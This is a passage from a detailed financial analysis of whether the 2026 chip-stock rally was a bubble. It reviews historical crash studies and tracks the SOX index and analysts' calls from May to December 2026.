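Only the Nasdaq in 2000 remains a match for the size of the gap, but the companies behind the 2026 reading were much more profitable for their price. At its peak in March 2000, the network-equipment maker Cisco was worth about $550 billion and earned about $2.7 billion in that financial year, so investors paid roughly 200 times its profits. At the end of May 2026, Nvidia traded at an estimated 21 to 31 times the next year's expected profits, and Micron at about ten. The difference is huge, even allowing for the optimism in forecasts. MSCI's *Feeling Déjà Vu After 25 Years?* (2025) also found that the top-performing American stocks were more profitable, faster-growing and cheaper than the leaders of 2000.

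The whole market looks less reassuring. In March 2000 the S&P 500 traded at 28.3 times the previous year's earnings, against an average of 17.0 over the preceding 20 years (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). Veneroso and Pasquali give 33, probably because they define earnings differently. The Shiller ratio, which divides prices by the average of ten years of inflation-adjusted profits, peaked at 44.19 in December 1999 and was back above 42 on 10 July 2026 (Webull, 2026). That ratio will look high whenever profits have recently jumped, as they had in 2026. But in October 2025 Bank of America's own equity strategists had found the S&P 500 above its dot-com levels on nine of 20 measures (Fortune, 2025).

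Comparisons with 2000 have misled careful people before. Veneroso and Pasquali argued in March 2021 that the American market was more extreme than at the dot-com peak and would probably crash too. Many of the speculative stocks they had in mind did collapse. The Nasdaq as a whole lost about a third in 2022, then recovered. According to FRED's *NASDAQ Composite*, it stood at 22,696 on 9 March 2026, about 70% higher than when they wrote.

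A 78% fall is possible even at the lower multiples of 2026, but for Micron most of it would have to come from lower profits. A stock at 200 times earnings can lose 78% with no change in profits if investors decide that 44 times is enough. Few investors would cut Micron's multiple from ten to 2.2 while profits held up. In the earlier example of a memory maker with a 74% gross margin, a 58% drop in memory prices cuts gross profit by 78%. DRAM would still cost more than three times as much as in February 2025 after such a drop.

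Cisco is a more useful warning than the internet start-ups because it was a profitable supplier. When its customers, many of them telephone and internet companies, stopped building networks, its orders fell sharply and it reported a loss for its 2001 financial year. Chipmakers in 2026 likewise depended on a few cloud companies continuing to build data centres. iTiger's *Top-Performing Nasdaq Stocks Are Partying Like They Did near the Peak* (2026), which compares the biggest winners of the two periods, attributes the dot-com bust to fundamentals that didn't support the price. Cisco's fundamentals also got worse after its share price had started to fall.

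### Two lost decades and one quick recovery

After a 36% fall, an index needs to gain 57% to get back to its peak. After a 78% fall it needs to gain about 350%, and after an 89% fall, more than 800%. This explains much of the difference in recovery times. The Dow passed its 1987 peak in August 1989, almost exactly two years after setting it. The Nasdaq did not pass its 2000 peak until April 2015, and the Dow did not pass its 1929 peak until November 1954.

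The 1987 fall ended early because very little had gone wrong outside the stock market. The morning after the crash, the Federal Reserve promised to lend banks whatever they needed. The economy and most companies' profits kept growing until 1990, and the Dow finished 1987 about 2% higher than it had started. The market had traded at a similar multiple of earnings in 1929, but profits then collapsed in the Depression.

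Veneroso and Pasquali point out that the Nasdaq lost most of its value after its 2000 peak during one of the mildest American recessions, even though the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to their lowest level in half a century. Cheap credit could keep the economy going, but it couldn't produce the profits that investors had expected when they bought the stocks.

If the SOX had repeated the 1987 crash from its level of 12,074 on 14 May 2026, it would have fallen 36% and ended slightly above its 200-day average. A repeat of 2000 would have taken it to about 2,700. The gap between the index and its 200-day average does not, on its own, show which of these crashes to prepare for.

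The recovery dates also depend on whether one counts dividends and inflation. People who had held shares since 1929 regained their buying power long before 1954, because they received dividends and consumer prices fell. Inflation delayed the Nasdaq's real recovery. Consumer prices rose by about 44% between March 2000 and the end of 2017, so the index needed to be near 7,270 to match its peak after inflation. It closed that year at 6,903, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

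An index can also recover by replacing companies that fail, but someone who owns a single stock can't do that. Interactive Brokers noted during the 2026 rally that Cisco and Intel had only recently passed their dot-com highs. Both companies survived, and the internet grew about as much as the optimists of 2000 had hoped, but people who bought either stock at the top waited about 25 years for it to return to the price they paid.

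## Whether sharp rises predict crashes

The last premise of the crash argument is that an index rarely gets 50% or 60% above its 200-day average without crashing afterwards. Hartnett's table of bubble peaks leaves out the rallies that weren't followed by a crash. Several researchers have instead counted every steep rise in their data. They found that a large fall is more likely after a steep rise, but that prices often climb much further first, and that investors who held on earned about an average return.

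### How a list of peaks inflates the risk

Take 1,000 imaginary two-year periods in the history of various stock indexes, and suppose they divide like this:

| At the start of the period | A fall of 40% or more followed | No such fall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| No wide gap | 60 | 840 | 900 |

A wide gap is a useful warning in this example, because the chance of a 40% fall is 40% after a wide gap and about 7% otherwise. But few people remember the 60 wide gaps that weren't followed by such a fall. Someone who lists famous bubbles will therefore include only the 40 cases in the top left corner, and will conclude that wide gaps always lead to a crash.

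Measuring each case at its peak exaggerates the loss as well. Suppose an index first gets 50% above its average at a price of 150, rises another 30% to 195, and then falls 40% to 117. A table of peaks shows a loss of 40%. Someone who bought at the warning, when the index was at 150, lost 22%, and someone who sold then missed a 30% rise before the index fell below the selling price.

Analysts can also bias a list by dropping cases that don't fit. FXStreet's *SOX hits extreme overbought levels* (2026) looked at a handful of earlier dates when the SOX had an extremely high relative strength index, the momentum gauge that Condorelli used. The longer-term return afterwards averaged −26%, but that average excludes 1998, and the SOX roughly doubled in 1999.

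### Chip stocks in 1995, 2000 and 2024

In June 2024, SentimenTrader reported that the chip companies in the S&P 1500, a broad American index, had as a group closed 60% above their 200-day average. This had happened only twice before in 60 years, in July 1995 and February 2000. These cases are better evidence than a list of bubbles because they were chosen by the size of the gap, regardless of what happened next.

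| First close 60% above average | Further rise to the high | Later fall from the high | One year after the first close | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | modest, over two months | about half | lower | higher |
| February 2000 | about 20%, over one month | 84% | about 40% lower | about 45% lower |
| June 2024 | about 7%, over one month | about 40% | about 7% lower | about 150% higher |

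The dates are for the S&P 1500 group. The falls and returns are for the SOX and are rounded, except for the 84%, which iTiger takes from Jonathan Krinsky, now at the brokerage BTIG. The 20% is an estimate. In the last month of the 2000 rally, the group's gap widened from 60% to 77% while the average was probably rising by 0.4% or 0.5% a day, which implies that prices rose by about a fifth.

Chip stocks fell by about 40% or more after all three readings, so their record supports the warning better than the Mississippi Company's does. But there are only three cases, and chip stocks fall that far fairly often anyway. The SOX lost more than half its value in 1997–98, about two-thirds in 2007–08 and 46% in 2021–22, and none of those falls began with chip stocks 60% above their average.

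Investors who held on after the peaks had very different results. After 2000, the SOX took 17 years to reach a new high, according to ByteTree. After June 2024, the chip group drifted and then weakened. By early 2025 it had closed below its 200-day average for 21 sessions in a row, ending a two-year stretch above it (SentimenTrader's *Are semiconductors flashing a warning that the AI-driven rally is over*). The tariff sell-off that April completed the 40% fall, but a year later the SOX was far above its 2024 high.

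Of the three rallies, the one in 1995 has the most in common with 2026, because it too depended on a shortage of memory chips. Computer makers were stocking up for the launch of Windows 95. Chipmakers built new factories, DRAM prices fell by roughly three-quarters in 1996, and Micron's shares lost about four-fifths of their value between September 1995 and the following summer. New memory factories took longer to build in 2026, so a similar glut might take longer to arrive.

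### The SOX's own gap in 2000

The SOX was much more than 62% above its 200-day average in March 2000. The technical analyst Meisler (2026) recalls in *Liftoff or Top?* that the index nearly doubled in the six weeks before its peak, which is enough to calculate a minimum for that gap.

Call the peak 100 and suppose the index stood at 55 six weeks earlier. Assume that it then rose in a straight line for 30 trading days, and that it had been at 55 for the whole of the previous 170 days:

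average = (170 × 55 + 30 × 77.5) / 200 ≈ 58.4

gap = 100 / 58.4 − 1 ≈ 71%

The true gap was wider because prices had been below 55 for much of that time. Meisler puts the SOX at around 500 when it began its sharp rise in 1999, and it peaked at about 1,333. Assuming a climb from 500 gives a gap of more than 100%.

The closest precedent for the SOX in May 2026 is therefore the SOX in February 2000, when it rose past 62% above its 200-day average. Hartnett's comparison with the Nasdaq points to the right months, but there was no need to go back to 1720 to find a gap that large. The May 2026 reading was also well below the index's record. *SOXX semiconductor ETF hits record 60% above 200-day average* (Cingari, 2026) reported a record that month, but for the SOXX fund, which started in 2001, after the dot-com peak.

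In June 2024, however, the SOX was only about 30% above its average, a smaller gap than in March, while the S&P 1500 group had a reading seen three times in 60 years. The two indexes contain many of the same companies, but Nvidia had driven most of the rally, and the SOX limits the weight of its largest members, whereas the S&P 1500 group doesn't.

### Other industries with a 50% gap

*Now Could Be the Time to Buy These 2 ETFS* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2026) tests the gap between price and 200-day average on a wider set of markets. Among 34 funds that each follow one industry or commodity, its analyst found 16 earlier occasions when a fund's price had risen 50% above that average.

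| Time after the signal | Average return on the fund | Share that beat an S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1% | 63% |
| One month | −0.6% | 33% |
| Six months | 22% | |
| One year | 18% | 33% |

An S&P 500 fund bought on the same dates also gained 18% on average over a year. Only a third of the stretched funds did better than that, so a few large gains must have raised their average.

The premise fails this test, the most direct one, but the sample is a poor match for chip stocks. Most of the cases are gold, silver, metals and oil, and the rest are solar companies in 2013 and retailers and regional banks in early 2021. It includes no technology fund from 2000. Returns at fixed dates also don't show any fall and recovery in between, so a fund could have dropped 40% in the spring and still count as a success by the following winter.

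Short-term tests can make sharp rises look more predictive than they are. SentimenTrader found that the technology sector showed a loss at some point in the next month after 11 of 13 earlier episodes (85%) when its stocks were far above both their 20-day and 200-day averages. But a price that moved up and down at random would close below its starting level at least once in 21 trading days about 88% of the time.

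A year later, Christians (2025), in *The overbought condition in technology suggests more upside*, looked for the distance above the 200-day average at which betting against the technology sector would have paid best. Returns were 29% a year when the sector was 20% above its average, and turned negative beyond 28%. This pattern is plausible, since moderate strength tends to continue and extreme strength may not. But he chose the 28% threshold using the same history he then tested it on, so it will probably work less well in future.

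### Forty industries that doubled

The best evidence on crashes comes from *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017), which doesn't use the 200-day average. Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, had argued that nobody could identify bubbles in advance, because stocks that had risen a lot did not go on to earn unusually low returns. *Bubbles for Fama* tests that claim.

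They divided American stocks into 48 industries and used monthly returns from 1926 to 2014. An industry qualified as a run-up if:

- it had returned at least 100% over two years
- it had beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years
- it had returned at least 50% over five years, which excludes most rebounds from a slump
- it contained at least ten companies

They dated each run-up to the first month in which an industry met all the conditions, so their method, unlike a list of peaks, uses only information that investors had at the time. They then counted no new run-up in that industry for the next two years, which gave them 40 run-ups in total. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any high point within the two years after a run-up was identified.

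Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed, and 17 of those lost 20% or more in a single month. Among the 19 that did not crash, software companies gained another 128% in the two years after August 1978, and industrial mining companies gained 110% after February 2005.

| | Average return after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 21 industries that crashed | −5% | −42% |
| 19 that did not | 21% | 46% |
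| All 40 | 7% | 0% |

Over two years, the losses and gains almost exactly cancelled out. The market also returned about 0% over the same periods, so Fama was right that the run-ups didn't predict a return below the market's. Treasury bills would have beaten the 40 industries by about ten percentage points, but with so few cases, that difference could be luck.

The risk of a crash depended heavily on the size of the run-up. Greenwood and his co-authors repeated the count with different thresholds, and with industry sectors in other countries from 1987 to 2012:

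| Minimum two-year gain, both outright and relative to the market | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups abroad | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (any two-year period) | | 14% | | 24% |
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

The higher risk of a crash after a sharp rise did not come with a higher chance of a further large gain, as it might have if these industries were simply more volatile. After a 50% run-up, 20% of American industries went on to beat Treasury bills by at least 40 percentage points over two years, compared with 13% after a 150% run-up. Greenwood and colleagues also compared industries with similar past volatility and found that the ones with run-ups still crashed much more often.

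Average returns were also worse after the largest rises. American industries that had gained at least 125% trailed the market by 14 percentage points on average over the next two years, so Fama's claim holds somewhat less well for rises that extreme.

The study's sample is weak because it has only 40 cases and they aren't independent. Nine of the 21 crashes belong to the booms of the late 1920s and late 1990s, and all 21 come from only about eight separate periods. Even if the cases were independent, a crash rate of 53% would be consistent with a true rate from about 37% to 68%. Sectors abroad give similar results, but many of those also boomed and crashed together.

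### Warning signs besides the price

Greenwood and his co-authors then looked for differences between the run-ups that crashed and those that didn't. They tested measures that earlier writers on bubbles had suggested, plus a new one, acceleration, which is the two-year return minus the first-year return. An industry that gains 10% in the first year and 120% over both has an acceleration of 1.10.

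| Average at the time of the run-up | Industries that crashed | Industries that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Companies that had issued at least 5% more shares, or gone public, within a year | 34% | 22% |
| One-year change in the industry's volatility ranking among all stocks | up 9 points | down 3 points |
| Extra return on younger companies | 5 points | −2 points |
| Shiller price-earnings ratio of the whole market | 25.5 | 19.1 |

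Trading volume didn't help predict crashes, although people often cite it as a symptom of a bubble. It was very high both in run-ups that crashed and in those that didn't. Sales growth didn't help either, so strong business results don't show that a run-up is safe. In the United States, volatility was useful only if it had recently risen, while abroad a high level was enough to be a warning.

Anyone who tries eleven measures on 40 cases will find some that seem to work purely by chance. Acceleration remained statistically significant under the strictest correction for this, and several of the other measures did under a looser one.

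### Applying the test to chip stocks

Chips appear in the study once, under electronic equipment, an industry whose run-up met the study's criteria in December 1999. The industry rose another 31% over the next three months, then fell 75%. Someone who bought in December 1999 was down 37% after one year and 56% after two.

In December 2025, five months before Hartnett's note, strategists at Ned Davis Research reported that chip stocks met the study's definition again. Chips accounted for three of the nine industry groups that had met it since 1991, they told Bloomberg (2025). They also applied the definition to single companies, and Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and AMD all met it. At the market's high on 30 October, 29 companies in the S&P 500 met it, compared with 46 at the worst point in 2000, according to Sherwood News' *Chip stocks are in a bubble, at least by this definition*. That count is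 a reasonable measure of how widespread large gains were, but the 53% crash rate is for industries and is not a reliable guide to the risk for one company.

The SOX would not have met the test in December. It had about doubled in two years, but the S&P 500 had risen by about half, so the SOX's lead was closer to 50 percentage points than to 100. Ned Davis presumably used a group in which Nvidia had a much larger weight. By the time of Hartnett's note, the SOX also met the test. It had risen 162% since 2 May 2024, while the S&P 500 had gained a little under 50%, a lead of more than 110 points.

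The study's figures imply a roughly 50% chance of a 40% fall within two years. The 80% figure doesn't apply because it requires a lead of 150 points over the market.

The other signs were mixed in May 2026:

- Acceleration was about 1.6, well above the average for run-ups that crashed. The SOX had made no progress in the first of the two years, which included the tariff sell-off, so all of the gain came in the second.
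- The Shiller ratio for the American market was around 40, far above either average in the study. The ratio has been higher in recent decades than it was for most of the twentieth century, though, so part of that difference reflects the era.
- The SOX's volatility was about normal until early May. It rose steeply only in June.
- The leaders were old companies. Intel, AMD and Micron all date from before 1980, whereas in the run-ups that crashed the younger companies had tended to do best.
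- Share issues were probably not a warning sign yet. Matching the average for run-ups that crashed would have required about ten of the SOX's 30 members to issue 5% more stock within a year, and companies with record profits have little need to do that. The listing of Cerebras suggests that the supply of new chip shares was starting to grow.

Acceleration is the best supported of these signs, so the chance of a crash was perhaps somewhat above one in two. The study doesn't support a more exact figure. The SOX went on to gain 87.8% in the second quarter, its largest quarterly rise since records began in 1994 (Axios' *Semiconductor stocks just had their best quarter ever* (2026)), so few earlier rallies are close matches.

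### When whole countries doubled

Goetzmann gives much lower odds. He collected annual returns for 41 national stock markets from 1900 to 2014, adjusted for inflation or converted to dollars, and found 58 cases in which a market doubled in a calendar year.

| | Halved in the next year | Doubled in the next year | Down by half after five years | Doubled after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After doubling in one year (58 cases) | 6.9% | 6.9% | 17.2% | 22.4% |
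| After doubling in three years (346 cases) | 4.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| All years | 2.1% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 16.9% |

He concludes that bubbles are booms that went bad, that most booms don't go bad, and that investors who think only of the disasters sell too early. His example is the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese bank whose shares doubled in 1602. Someone who sold in 1603 would have missed 20 good years, and the price took about 80 years to fall back to where it had started.

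His odds are low partly because his definition of a crash is strict. A market has to be down by half at the end of a calendar year, and the five-year column counts only its level at the end of the fifth year. The American market doubled in the three years to 1928 and had lost 60% by the end of 1931. But by the end of 1933 it had recovered to 36% below its 1928 level, so the five-year column doesn't count the 1929 crash. The odds are also lower because national markets fall less sharply than the stocks of single industries.

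Even so, both studies found that crashes were more likely after sharp rises. After a market doubled in a single year, the chance that it would halve in the next was about three times as high as usual. The main disagreement is that Goetzmann found the chance of another doubling rose just as much, while Greenwood and his co-authors found no such increase. The results may differ because many of Goetzmann's cases are small emerging markets, or Germany and Japan around the Second World War, where very large moves in both directions were common.

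Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the investment firm GMO, takes the opposite view of booms. *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026) defines a bubble as an inflation-adjusted price two standard deviations above its long-term trend. GMO studied more than 300 bubbles across all kinds of assets and found that prices returned to trend in all but a few cases, such as oil after 1970, where the old trend no longer applied. Grantham expects the American market to return to its trend "sooner or later".

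Grantham's claim that prices return to trend has no deadline, so it is hard to reconcile with a two-year crash rate and hard to prove wrong. If GMO draws its trend line through a full price history, the years after a bubble also help determine where the line goes, which makes a return to it look more certain than it was at the time. Grantham also compares prices with a trend that covers decades, and a stock can be 62% above its 200-day average while still below such a trend.

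### Individual stocks far above their average

Research on moving averages seems to contradict the crash studies. In *Moving average distance as a predictor of equity returns*, Avramov, Kaplanski and Subrahmanyam rank American stocks by the 21-day to 200-day ratio described earlier and test a portfolio that buys the stocks with the highest ratios and bets against those with the lowest. The portfolio earned about 9% a year more than its exposure to known sources of return could explain, and the gains exceeded a big investor's trading costs.

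Avramov and colleagues used data from mid-1977 to October 2015, according to UCLA Anderson Review, a period that includes the dot-com crash. They sorted stocks into ten groups by past returns and found that the ratio predicted later returns within every group, so it reflects more than momentum.

Most of the profit came from the stocks the portfolio bought, which suggests that stocks far above their average tend to keep doing well. But the test compares stocks with one another, month by month. If every chip stock falls 40% and the rest of the market falls 50%, a portfolio that owns chip stocks and bets against other stocks makes money, while an investor who owns only chip stocks loses 40%.

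The length of the average matters too. Ko and his co-authors found overreaction when they compared prices with a 10-day average, and Schaeffer's results fit both findings. Its analyst also looked at more than 30 occasions when an industry fund had risen 25% above its 50-day average. These funds lost 3% on average over the next month, but had gained more than 35% after a year. SMH, the VanEck chip fund, reached that level in early May 2026. A burst of buying may well push prices too high for a few weeks even when the longer trend continues.

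### High odds, ordinary returns and bad timing

Of the 40 industries, 21 crashed, but the average return across all 40 was normal. Industries that kept rising made up for the ones that crashed, and many of the crashes started from a higher price than when the run-up qualified. On average, the 21 industries that crashed peaked six months after qualifying, and their prices rose another 30% in between. After a 30% gain, a 40% fall leaves a loss of 22%, as in the imaginary index above.

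Individual cases varied widely around the averages. In nine of the 21 cases the fall began within three months, and the industry was down 41% after a year. In the other 12, it was up 22% after a year, so anyone who had correctly predicted a crash and bet on it was still losing money. By the end of the second year the two groups were much closer, with losses of 49% and 37%.

Greenwood and his co-authors conclude that beating the market by selling after a run-up is almost impossible over one year. Over two years or more, it is feasible if the investor also uses signs such as price acceleration and share issuance. Moving the money into Treasury bills worked better than moving it into other stocks, because the rest of the market tended to fall too. In the 21 cases with a crash, the market lost an average of 13% over two years.

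Even knowing that a price has peaked doesn't tell investors when it will collapse. Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood studied American stocks since 1980 that had doubled within six months and later lost at least half their value. According to Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*, about a quarter of them took more than a year after the peak to fall that far. The study included only stocks that crashed, so it doesn't show how likely a crash is. There were more than 5,000 such stocks, according to The Evidence-Based Investor, and at the peak analysts expected the average one to return 52% over the next year.

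Talk of a bubble isn't a reliable signal either. Klement notes that press warnings about Yahoo were most common about a year before its shares peaked, and that there were about half as many when the crash began. By contrast, the press called GameStop a bubble in 2021 while its price was still rising, though he describes that as the exception.

The Ned Davis strategists advised avoiding chip stocks once the AI trade had turned, rather than selling immediately. An investor who sold the SOX in December 2025 because of their finding would have sold at about 7,300 and missed a rise of roughly two-thirds before Hartnett's note. A 40% crash from the index's 14 May level of 12,074 would have taken it to about 7,240, close to that investor's selling price.

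## What chip stocks did from May to December 2026

The SOX rose another 21% after Hartnett's note of 14 May to a record on 22 June, then lost more than 40% in five months. On 4 December it closed at 9,362.48, which was 36% below the record and 22.5% below its level on the day of the note, but still up 32% for the year.

### From the June record to December

*Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the record close as 14,634.72. The table compares other closes with that record and with the 14 May close.

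| Date | SOX | Since 14 May | From the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 12,074 | | |
| 29 May | 12,829 | +6.3% | |
| 3 June | 13,917 | +15.3% | |
| 22 June | 14,635 | +21.2% | |
| 30 June | 14,026 | +16.2% | −4.2% |
| 31 July | about 11,200 | −7% | −23% |
| 30 September | 12,629 | +4.6% | −13.7% |
| 6 October | 13,218 | +9.5% | −9.7% |
| 16 October | 11,137 | −7.8% | −23.9% |
| 30 October | 10,689 | −11.5% | −27.0% |
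| 4 November | 10,269 | −15.0% | −29.8% |
| 5 November | about 9,010 | −25.4% | −38.4% |
| 13 November | 10,146 | −16.0% | −30.7% |
| 20 November | 8,409 | −30.4% | −42.5% |
| 30 November | 9,439 | −21.8% | −35.5% |
| 3 December | 10,002 | −17.2% | −31.7% |
| 4 December | 9,362 | −22.5% | −36.0% |

Two rows in the table are estimates. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, reports a 20.6% loss for July but no closing level, and the 87.8% gain for the second quarter implies a June close slightly above 14,026. For the fall on 5 November, the table uses 12.25%, the figure given by both Ehsan and International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026) reports 11.48%.

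The gap kept widening for about three weeks after the note. Hartnett and colleagues later put it at 76% on 3 June, and Benzinga reports that the SOXX fund's gap peaked near 85% around then. Both figures are above the 73% for France in 1720, during the Mississippi bubble. By July Hartnett's team no longer used that bubble as a comparison, and ranked the June reading second only to March 2000.

Chip stocks fell sharply on the way to the record. *Semiconductor stocks just had their worst week since 2020* (Amir, 2026) was written on 13 June, nine days before the index peaked. After July's fall the index recovered through September, and on 6 October it was within 10% of the record. It then fell for eight sessions in a row, losing 15.7%. That was its longest losing run since October 2008, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026). The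 S&P 500 lost only 1.6% between 6 and 19 October.

The SOX lost 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November, the first time since 2008 that it had lost more than 10% in two consecutive months. November was also volatile, with one-day falls of 12.25%, 10.73% and 7.88% within 14 sessions. The last of these came on 24 November, but the index finished that week 9% higher, so the week's three other sessions must have added about 19% in total.

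The SOX closed 42.5% below its record on 20 November and may have closed even lower on 24 November. By daily prices, it passed the 40% threshold that Greenwood and his co-authors used to define a crash. But they used monthly returns, and the index lost about a third from the end of June to the end of November. By that measure, the decline will count as a crash only if the index falls further.

### How the 62% gap disappeared

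On 14 May, the index was 62% above its 200-day average, which was therefore about 7,450. An immediate return to the average would have taken a 38% fall. When the index fell through the average at the end of October, it was only about 11% lower than on the day of Hartnett's note, and the average had risen by about 45%, to about 10,800. The October average is estimated by joining the known closes with straight lines.

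Most of the 62% gap therefore closed because the average rose. The large losses came after the gap had closed. On 4 November the SOX was about 5% below its average, roughly where the Dow had been relative to its own average on the Friday before the October 1987 crash. The next day the SOX fell 12.25%.

By 4 December the average was about 11,000, and the index was about 15% below it. These estimates could be off by about two percentage points, which is too little to change whether the index was above or below the average.

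### How the early-June advice worked out

Hartnett had called early June "ripe for taking some off table". The next table follows $100 held in the SOX at the close on 3 June, leaving out dividends, interest and tax.

| What the investor did | Worth on 6 October | Worth on 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Held | $95 | $67 |
| Sold a quarter and stayed out | $96 | $75 |
| Sold everything and stayed out | $100 | $100 |
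| Sold everything, bought back at the end of July | $118 | $84 |

This was excellent advice for chip stocks. An investor who sold on 29 May, when the index was only 5% below the record it set on 3 June, still avoided a 27% loss. The investor who bought back in July was well ahead of the others in early October but had lost that lead by December, when they had $84, still a quarter more than the investor who never sold.

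"Some" is an important word, however. An investor who sold a quarter of the holding avoided only a quarter of the loss.

Hartnett was also writing about stocks and technology in general. The S&P 500 was up 10% for the year at the end of May, and American stocks were up 8.2% in his team's December note, before falling another 1.5% on 4 December. Someone who trimmed an ordinary index fund in early June avoided a loss of perhaps 2% or 3% and earned some interest. The advice was very good for the one group of stocks that his sentence about bubbles concerned, but it barely mattered for most other holdings. It was also only one of the dozens of calls that strategists make.

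The bubble comparison came with no date or instruction, so it needs a different test. An investor who took the 62% reading as a reason to sell on 14 May missed a 21% rise over the next five weeks. The index was below its 14 May level by mid-July, above it again by the end of September, and stayed below it after mid-October. On 4 December that investor was 29% better off than someone who had held, but had been worse off for about half of the summer and early autumn.

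The SOX also fell more slowly from its June record than the Dow and the Nasdaq did from their peaks in 1929, 1987 and 2000. Those indexes lost between 36% and 48% in roughly the first two months, whereas the SOX was down 23% at the end of July and only 10% in early October. The SOX took until November to lose as much as the Dow had by October 1987.

### The analyst who said to buy

Vivek Arya, who covers chip companies at Bank of America, disagreed with his colleague Hartnett in July. He counted nine earlier drawdowns of more than 10% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and advised clients to buy during the latest one.

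Arya looked right for about two months. In mid-July the SOX was at about 11,700, 20% below its record. An investor who bought then was up 13% by 6 October but down 20% by 4 December. An investor who bought at the end of July did somewhat better, with an 18% gain that turned into a 16% loss.

The count could not have come out any other way, because the SOX set a record in June 2026 and so had by definition recovered from every earlier drawdown. A list of dips made just after a record contains only dips that ended well, which is the reverse of the problem with Hartnett's table of bubble peaks.

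In the drawdown that ended in April 2025, one of several since ChatGPT's release, the index fell about 40%. Someone who bought as soon as it was down 10% then saw it fall by another third. Those buyers turned out to be right over a longer period, and Arya may too, but a rule of buying after a 10% fall doesn't predict how much further the index will fall.

In the bank's monthly survey, 61% of fund managers expected the largest cloud companies not to announce cuts to AI spending before the end of 2026. In his July note, Hartnett treated that agreement as a reason to bet against chip stocks. He also noted that investors hadn't sold. Eight chip funds took in $2.3 billion that week, bringing their total for the year to $46 billion, or 31% of their assets. By then, SOXL, a fund that aims for three times the daily return of a chip index, had fallen 55% from its peak.

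### A sell signal that ended too early

The Bull & Bear Indicator rose from 7.6 in the May note to 8.0 about a week later, triggering its sell signal. Fund managers had cut their cash to 3.9% and raised their allocation to stocks by a record amount in a month, according to *BofA's Hartnett sees sell signal for risk assets* (2026). After the 17 such signals since 2002, global stocks had lost an average of 2–3% over the following two to three months, which is a fairly weak reason to sell.

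The indicator rose to 9.6 in July, its highest reading ever, and was still at 8.8 at the start of October. It fell from 8.1 to 7.4 in mid-October, which ended the sell signal, 许 reported in *精准预测大跌的美银Hartnett：“卖出信号”已经结束*. The SOX lost 13% between the end of May and 16 October, then another 24% by 20 November, after the signal had ended.

Hartnett's advice was better than his indicator here, because he told clients that the end of a sell signal wasn't a signal to buy. Before returning to riskier assets, he required the Federal Reserve to raise rates on 28 October to restore its credibility, and worries about AI borrowing to ease. Neither had happened when he wrote.

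The bank has a separate rule for buying, which gives a signal when a net 88% of the world's stock indexes are below both their 50-day and 200-day averages. In mid-October the figure was 52%. Hartnett's team thus treats a price below its average as a sign of fear, just as it treats a price far above it as a sign of excitement. But the buying rule covers many countries at once and has a fixed threshold, which the May comparison lacked.

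### The railways

At the start of October, Hartnett replaced his comparison to France with a better one. He called AI the biggest bubble since the railways and described two American railway booms in some detail, according to 卜 in *美银Hartnett：2000年3月“科网泡沫”峰值前6个月*.

In the first, railway shares tripled between 1861 and 1872 and the network grew from 35,000 to 70,000 miles. Construction reached about 5% of GDP. Then the Franco-Prussian War tightened credit and European investors moved their money back to Europe. The bank Jay Cooke & Company failed in 1873, and about 115 railways went bankrupt over the next 12 months.

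The second boom was faster. Railway shares rose two and a half times between 1877 and 1881 and at one point made up 63% of the American stock market's value. Annual construction quadrupled in four years, which left too many railways competing for the same freight. Freight rates fell, profits collapsed, and a banking crisis and a three-year recession followed.

In these cases, unlike that of the Mississippi Company, companies borrowed heavily to build useful things before anyone knew how much they would earn. Hartnett also pointed out differences between the AI and railway booms. He expected the largest cloud companies to spend 3.5–4% of GDP on AI in 2027, less than the railways' 5%. Chip prices were rising, while freight rates had fallen about 5% a year. But government bond yields had been falling during both railway booms, and in October 2026 the yield on ten-year American bonds was 5.33%,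 the highest since 2002.

Comparing chip prices with freight rates is odd, because railways sold freight services, while data-centre owners buy chips. A chip is closer to a steel rail, and the equivalent of a freight rate would be the price that AI companies can charge for computing. High chip prices are good for chipmakers, but they don't make data centres profitable.

Two weeks later Hartnett made chip prices the variable to watch for 2027. If they kept rising, he thought, the AI arms race between America and China was still on and investors would return to technology shares in mid-November. If they fell, that would mean tighter credit for AI companies and a peak in the growth of their spending. (He meant the prices of chips, not of chip shares.)

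Money kept flowing into technology funds. In mid-October they were on course to take in $196 billion for the year, and by mid-November they were on course for $222 billion, according to 金融界's *美国银行研报称全球股票基金今年流入1.4万亿美元创纪录* (2026). But chip shares fell 17% in the week after 13 November. By then Hartnett was writing of "peak AI", and his team said that many investors sounded pessimistic but hardly any had bet on a fall.

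### Strain among AI's borrowers

The best-documented change in the autumn was in the bond market. The 2031 bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, at one point yielded over 11 percentage points more than government bonds. The price of insuring its debt implied a 63% chance of default within five years.

A standard approximation connects the two numbers:

chance of default in five years ≈ 1 − e^(−5 × extra yield / (1 − recovery))

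Recovery is the share of the debt that lenders get back after a default, usually assumed to be 40%. With that assumption, an extra yield of 11 points implies a 60% chance of default, close to the 63% from the insurance market. Both figures overstate the true chance, since investors also want to be paid for taking the risk, but they still show that lenders were seriously worried about CoreWeave.

The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, a software company with a large data-centre business, also rose steeply in October. In July it had been 0.87% a year. By the start of October, Oracle's long-term bonds yielded 8.4%, Meta's 7.5% and Google's 6.9%.

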